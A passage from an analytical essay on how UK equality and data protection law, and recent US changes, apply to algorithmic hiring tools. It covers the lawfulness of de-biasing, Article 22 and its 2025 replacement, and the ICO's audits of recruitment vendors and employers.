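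The theory is persuasive for a feature like the women's college, but how widely it applies depends on how closely judges require a proxy to match the protected characteristic. British courts have looked for a near-exact match. If they continue to do so, most bias in hiring models will still be treated as indirect discrimination under section 19. A claimant would also need evidence of how the model worked, which rejected candidates rarely have. The paper's emphasis on indirect discrimination therefore still suits most cases, but it was wrong to leave out direct discrimination almost entirely.

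### When de-biasing is itself discrimination

The ban on direct discrimination protects men as well as women, and white candidates as well as black ones. If an employer adds five points to every woman's score to close a gap, it treats men less favourably because of sex. The Equality Act does allow employers to treat disabled people more favourably than others. Under strict conditions, it also lets them use a characteristic such as sex or race to choose between equally qualified candidates, but this would not cover automatic bonus points.

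The CDEI warned that some technical de-biasing methods could amount to unlawful positive discrimination. It regarded reweighting training data by a protected characteristic as risky, but resampling the data as probably acceptable.

HireVue's group-error formula gives each group's average error equal weight. If the training data has 900 majority candidates and 100 minority candidates, each minority candidate's error counts nine times as much as a majority candidate's, so the formula reweights errors by a protected characteristic. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues described the formula without asking whether it would be lawful in the UK.

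Yet a developer could get the same result by resampling. If the developer copied each minority record nine times, the data would contain 900 records from each group, and the ordinary average error would be exactly half HireVue's corrected error, so a model that minimised one would also minimise the other. A legal distinction between the two methods is hard to defend if resampling means copying records, but it makes more sense if resampling means collecting data on new people, which gives the model more information about the smaller group.

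HireVue would have a reasonable defence of the formula, because the trained model could score identical answers identically without knowing anyone's race. A rejected white candidate could reply that the developer chose the weights because of race, and that he would have passed without them. The defence looks stronger where the weighting corrects poor accuracy for an under-represented group. HireVue's penalty for breaking the four-fifths rule looks harder to defend, because it pushes the model towards a particular balance of results even if that makes it less accurate. Removing a feature such as speaking speed for every candidate carries less risk than either method.

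American law also restricts de-biasing. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held this unlawful, as the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. But the court left room for employers to consider fairness when designing a test, before anyone takes it, and vendors do most of their de-biasing at that stage.

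The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, an American employer might face a claim of intentional discrimination for using a model whose developer had removed features to pass the four-fifths rule.

### The position in 2026

Britain still regulates hiring algorithms mainly through general equality law. In 2020 the CDEI found no EHRC guidance on how the Equality Act applied to algorithmic recruitment and recommended that the commission produce some. The EHRC's 2022 guidance on AI was written for public bodies. In March 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, which covers employers more generally. However, an employer cannot rely on government guidance as a defence to a discrimination claim.

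In a prominent British case, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier, claimed that Uber Eats' facial recognition checks discriminated against him because of race. He received a settlement in March 2024, before the tribunal's final hearing, so the case set no precedent on how a tribunal should apply section 19 to an algorithm. The case also concerned access to existing work, not recruitment.

The US rule has lost much of its official support. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, as quoted in McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). The order made such cases a low priority for the EEOC and other agencies, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office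 of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they pressure employers to make decisions based on race.

Other agencies have since been removing the guidelines from their regulations. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, which took effect on 26 October 2026, covered the version for federal contractors. The EEOC has its own version, and the proposal to rescind it was under White House review that October, although HR Daily Advisor described the contractor regulations as the only ones containing the guidelines.

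The Justice Department's opinion, however, does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out. It also does not address age discrimination claims, which fall under a separate statute. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that civil rights law remains one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

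These changes could affect the products a British employer buys, though not its duties under section 19. American vendors built their bias tests around the guidelines, and some may test less thoroughly if federal agencies stop using those guidelines. A British employer would then have to ask for the figures itself, ideally how many of its own applicants passed and how many were rejected.

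## Data protection rights and what the UK regulator found in practice

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues also argued that data protection law might already prohibit hiring by software alone. Parliament has since relaxed the rule they relied on. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has found that many employers are probably leaving decisions to software without realising it.

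### The argument against fully automated hiring

In 2020, Article 22 of the GDPR restricted solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The authors reasoned as follows:

1. Getting or losing a chance of a job is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The ICO's guidance at the time gave "e-recruiting practices without human intervention" as an example.
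2. Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions in only three cases: the person explicitly consented, the decision was necessary for a contract with that person, or the law authorised it. The authors thought the last of these unlikely ever to cover hiring software.
3. Consent must be free, and European regulators had advised that people can probably never consent freely in an employment relationship.
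4. An employer would struggle to show that it needed software to make the decision in order to enter into an employment contract.

If every step holds, an employer could not lawfully let software reject candidates, however well the vendor had de-biased it.

The authors acknowledged weak points in their argument. A job applicant is not yet an employee, so an employer might say that applicants can consent freely, though the authors doubted that the EU's Court of Justice would agree. An employer with thousands of applications might also argue that it could not sort them without automated tools.

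The authors' main doubt was about how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, which they thought the law left unclear. In April 2019, for example, press reports accused Amazon of automatically sacking unproductive warehouse workers, but it later emerged that a supervisor could always reverse the decision. If a manager who approves whatever the software recommends counts as human involvement, an employer can easily avoid Article 22. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment, the regulator's guidance had long required more than a "rubber stamp". That reduces the legal doubt, but a rejected candidate still cannot see whether the manager read the application.

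Article 22 also entitled people to a human decision, not to a fair one, and human recruiters discriminate too.

### Explanations and impact assessments

Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them and, "at least in those cases", obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues suggested that "at least" might extend this right to decisions that software only partly makes. Employers would then be unable to avoid explaining a system by adding a human to the process. They acknowledged that this reading was controversial and that no UK court had ruled on it. European regulators recommended telling people which factors a system considers and their overall weight, so that people could challenge the result.

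Employers also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment is a written study of the risks and the measures that will reduce them. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards expected almost any machine-learning hiring tool to need one, and suggested that the duty might amount to a requirement to de-bias. That seems too strong, because an employer has to consider bias and plan a response, but the GDPR does not say how small the differences between groups must be.

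In *Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* (2021), Aislinn Kelly-Lyth agreed that equality and data protection law already covered biased hiring software, but found that enforcement of both was very limited in the UK, partly because the systems are so opaque. Candidates who do not know that software scored their applications have no reason to ask how it works, and those who cannot see how other people fared will struggle to prove indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth proposed that employers publish their impact assessments in redacted form, with incentives at first and a legal duty later. This would add fairly little work, since employers have to write the assessments anyway, but its value depends on how well they write them.

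### Two rulings from the EU's court

The Court of Justice has since answered some of the questions the paper left open. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency had supplied a score to a bank, which refused the applicant a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. By analogy, a vendor's fit score could count as an automated decision even if a manager formally rejects the candidate. This would close much of the gap the paper identified, although a court would still have to decide how heavily the manager relied on the score.

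In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

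The court suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues had doubted that such "counterfactual" explanations helped much in practice, and their doubts remain reasonable for hiring. A candidate can use the information that another year's experience would have been enough, but a candidate told that slightly faster reactions in a game would have changed the score would still not know whether reaction speed matters for the job or whether measuring it disadvantages older people.

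UK courts may take both rulings into account but do not have to follow them, because the EU court decided them after its authority over the UK ended. *Dun & Bradstreet* will probably be more persuasive, since UK law still contains the right to meaningful information, while Parliament has replaced the article that the court interpreted in *SCHUFA*.

Enforcement in the EU may now move faster than in Britain. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for giving people too little information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In November 2026 the Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, chose recruitment using AI as its topic for coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*.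 The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on high-risk systems, including hiring software, but an amendment has postponed those duties to December 2027.

### What the 2025 Act changed

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment report describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. An employer can now rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data when it lets software reject candidates. It must tell candidates about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human review if they ask. The old rule still governs decisions made before 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

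| Step in the paper's argument | UK position since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hiring decisions have significant effects | Still holds |
| Solely automated decisions need consent, contractual necessity or legal authorisation | No longer holds, unless the decision uses special category data |
| Candidates can rarely consent freely | Still holds in most cases, but the employer can rely on another legal ground |
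| Automated decisions are rarely necessary for an employment contract | Still holds, but the employer can rely on another legal ground |

The regulator agrees with much of the paper's reasoning. The ICO says in its *Lawful basis* chapter that candidates may feel unable to refuse consent for fear of losing their chance of the job. It also rejects contractual necessity as a ground for shortlisting, because the employer does not yet know whom it will hire and will never have a contract with most applicants. This defeats the argument about sorting thousands of applications. But the ICO recommends a different ground, legitimate interests, which allows an employer to use personal data for a genuine purpose if the use is necessary and its effect on candidates does not outweigh the benefit. The paper's conclusion that fully automated hiring is plausibly illegal therefore no longer describes UK law.

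Stricter rules still apply to special category data, which includes information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. An employer that bases an automated decision even partly on such data must meet an extra condition, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not special category data, although the Equality Act protects both.

The Act strengthens one part of the paper's argument. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so an employer cannot rely on a manager who approves decisions without reviewing them. Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's characteristics, as a vendor's fit score does.

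### Vendors: the 2024 audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the regulator audited companies that develop or sell AI recruitment tools. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) does not name them. Auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff. They covered software that finds candidates, scores applications and assesses games or interview transcripts. They excluded tools that process biometric data, such as facial analysis or emotion detection in video interviews, and tools that use generative AI, such as chatbots based on large language models.

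The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. Many vendors monitored accuracy and bias, but one had launched a tool without a planned accuracy test, on the basis that it was "at least better than random". The tool's grades were only meant to guide recruiters, and the ICO said that being better than random would not usually be good enough if software made the decision alone.

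Vendors often used the four-fifths rule as their minimum threshold for bias, which supports the paper's claim that an American benchmark came to the UK with the products. The ICO described the rule without discussing whether it has any standing in UK law, so vendors could easily read the report as approval.

Several vendors guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. The ICO found that such guesses worked only for broad categories, such as white, black and Asian, and were too unreliable to monitor bias effectively. Some vendors also had no lawful basis for guessing, and candidates often did not know that this was happening. One company let recruiters use the guesses to filter people in or out of a list of suggested candidates.

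Wrong guesses can also make a biased tool look fair. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 black candidates take a test, and 500 of the white candidates and 360 of the black candidates pass. The ratio of selection rates is 0.72, so the test fails the four-fifths rule. Now suppose the vendor's software puts 20% of each group in the wrong category, regardless of who passed:

- The 1,000 people labelled white include 800 white and 200 black candidates, of whom 400 + 72 = 472 pass.
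- The 1,000 people labelled black include 800 black and 200 white candidates, of whom 288 + 100 = 388 pass.

The measured ratio is 388 ÷ 472 = 0.82, so the same test now meets the rule. Random errors of this kind mix the two groups and shrink the apparent gap between them.

The audits also bear on whether the vendor or the employer owes candidates an explanation, a question the paper left open. Some vendors tried to pass all responsibility to their clients. In one case, the vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, similarly concluded that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

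Most vendors had completed an impact assessment, some only shortly before the audit. One maker of game-based tests had left questions unfinished and had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite significant changes to the tool. Kelly-Lyth proposed that employers publish documents like these. Doing so would tell candidates little about how a tool works, but it might embarrass companies into writing better ones.

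### Employers: the 2026 report

The vendors told auditors that their tools were only meant to support human recruiters. The ICO wrote to 37 organisations during 2025 to find out how employers used such tools. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers, not an audit or investigation. Most employers thought they were using software to support decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

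That is 43% of the employers it contacted, but it is not an estimate for the whole country. The regulator chose employers that seemed likely to use automation, sometimes because a vendor had featured them in a case study. The regulator also reports that a survey of 1,000 recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, found that 37% automated rejections entirely. Zinc's respondents were describing their own practice, which the regulator's evidence suggests employers often misjudge.

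The misjudgement usually concerned candidates with low scores. In one of the ICO's case studies, software labels candidates green, amber or red, and the hiring manager can read everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A successful candidate in the same recruitment round may have had a proper human review.

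This largely confirms what Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards suspected about rubber-stamping. It also undermines a vendor's assurance that its tool only assists recruiters, because the legal position depends on what the manager does with the score. An employer that buys the tool to save time has an incentive not to read the applications at the bottom of the list.

Many employers used yes-or-no "kill questions" to remove applicants who lacked the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. In a finding that favours employers, the ICO's *Key findings* chapter says that the result is not a "decision" for these purposes, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. Equality law still applies, however. An employer that automatically rejects everyone without a driving licence may have to justify the rule to people whose disability prevents them from driving.

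Employers explained the tools poorly. They tended to provide general privacy notices, and the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* chapter reports little evidence that they gave meaningful information about the tools' logic and no evidence that they gave any about accuracy. One employer told rejected candidates that they could ask for human review but had no process for handling requests. Most of these discussions took place under the old law, but the new Act requires similar safeguards.

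According to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* chapter, many employers said they asked vendors about bias testing or ran their own trials, and employers typically offered disabled candidates an alternative such as a telephone interview. But many had not fully assessed whether their results were discriminatory, and only a few regularly reviewed outcomes. The regulator did not study what happened to candidates, so its report cannot show whether any of the tools discriminated.

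### Whether candidates can use these rights

Starting a data protection challenge is easier than starting an equality claim, because a candidate can ask an employer for an explanation without a lawyer or any statistics. Yet employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The regulator could not say why. Some candidates may have accepted the result or moved on, but others could not have known there was an automated decision to contest, as one would expect from Kelly-Lyth's argument.

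Candidates who do complain depend heavily on the regulator. All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. The ICO has asked them for proof and has not announced any penalties. In June 2026, campaigners threatened it with legal action, accusing it of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). If the regulator does not pursue individual complaints, a candidate may have to go to court, which removes much of the advantage of data protection law described in the paper.

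Few British disputes over hiring software have become public. In one, three make-up artists at MAC, a brand owned by Estée Lauder, challenged their redundancies after an assessment that included a HireVue video interview. One of them told the BBC that she had done well on skills but lost her job after the software scored her body language poorly. The women settled out of court, which does not establish that the software was biased or inaccurate, or that the employer broke the law. Existing staff can also challenge a redundancy as unfair dismissal, which external applicants cannot do, so the case is a poor guide to a rejected applicant's chances.

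The rules for employers are still being developed. The ICO consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was still a draft in June. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it would take into account when enforcing the law. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator was still collecting evidence for the code in October.
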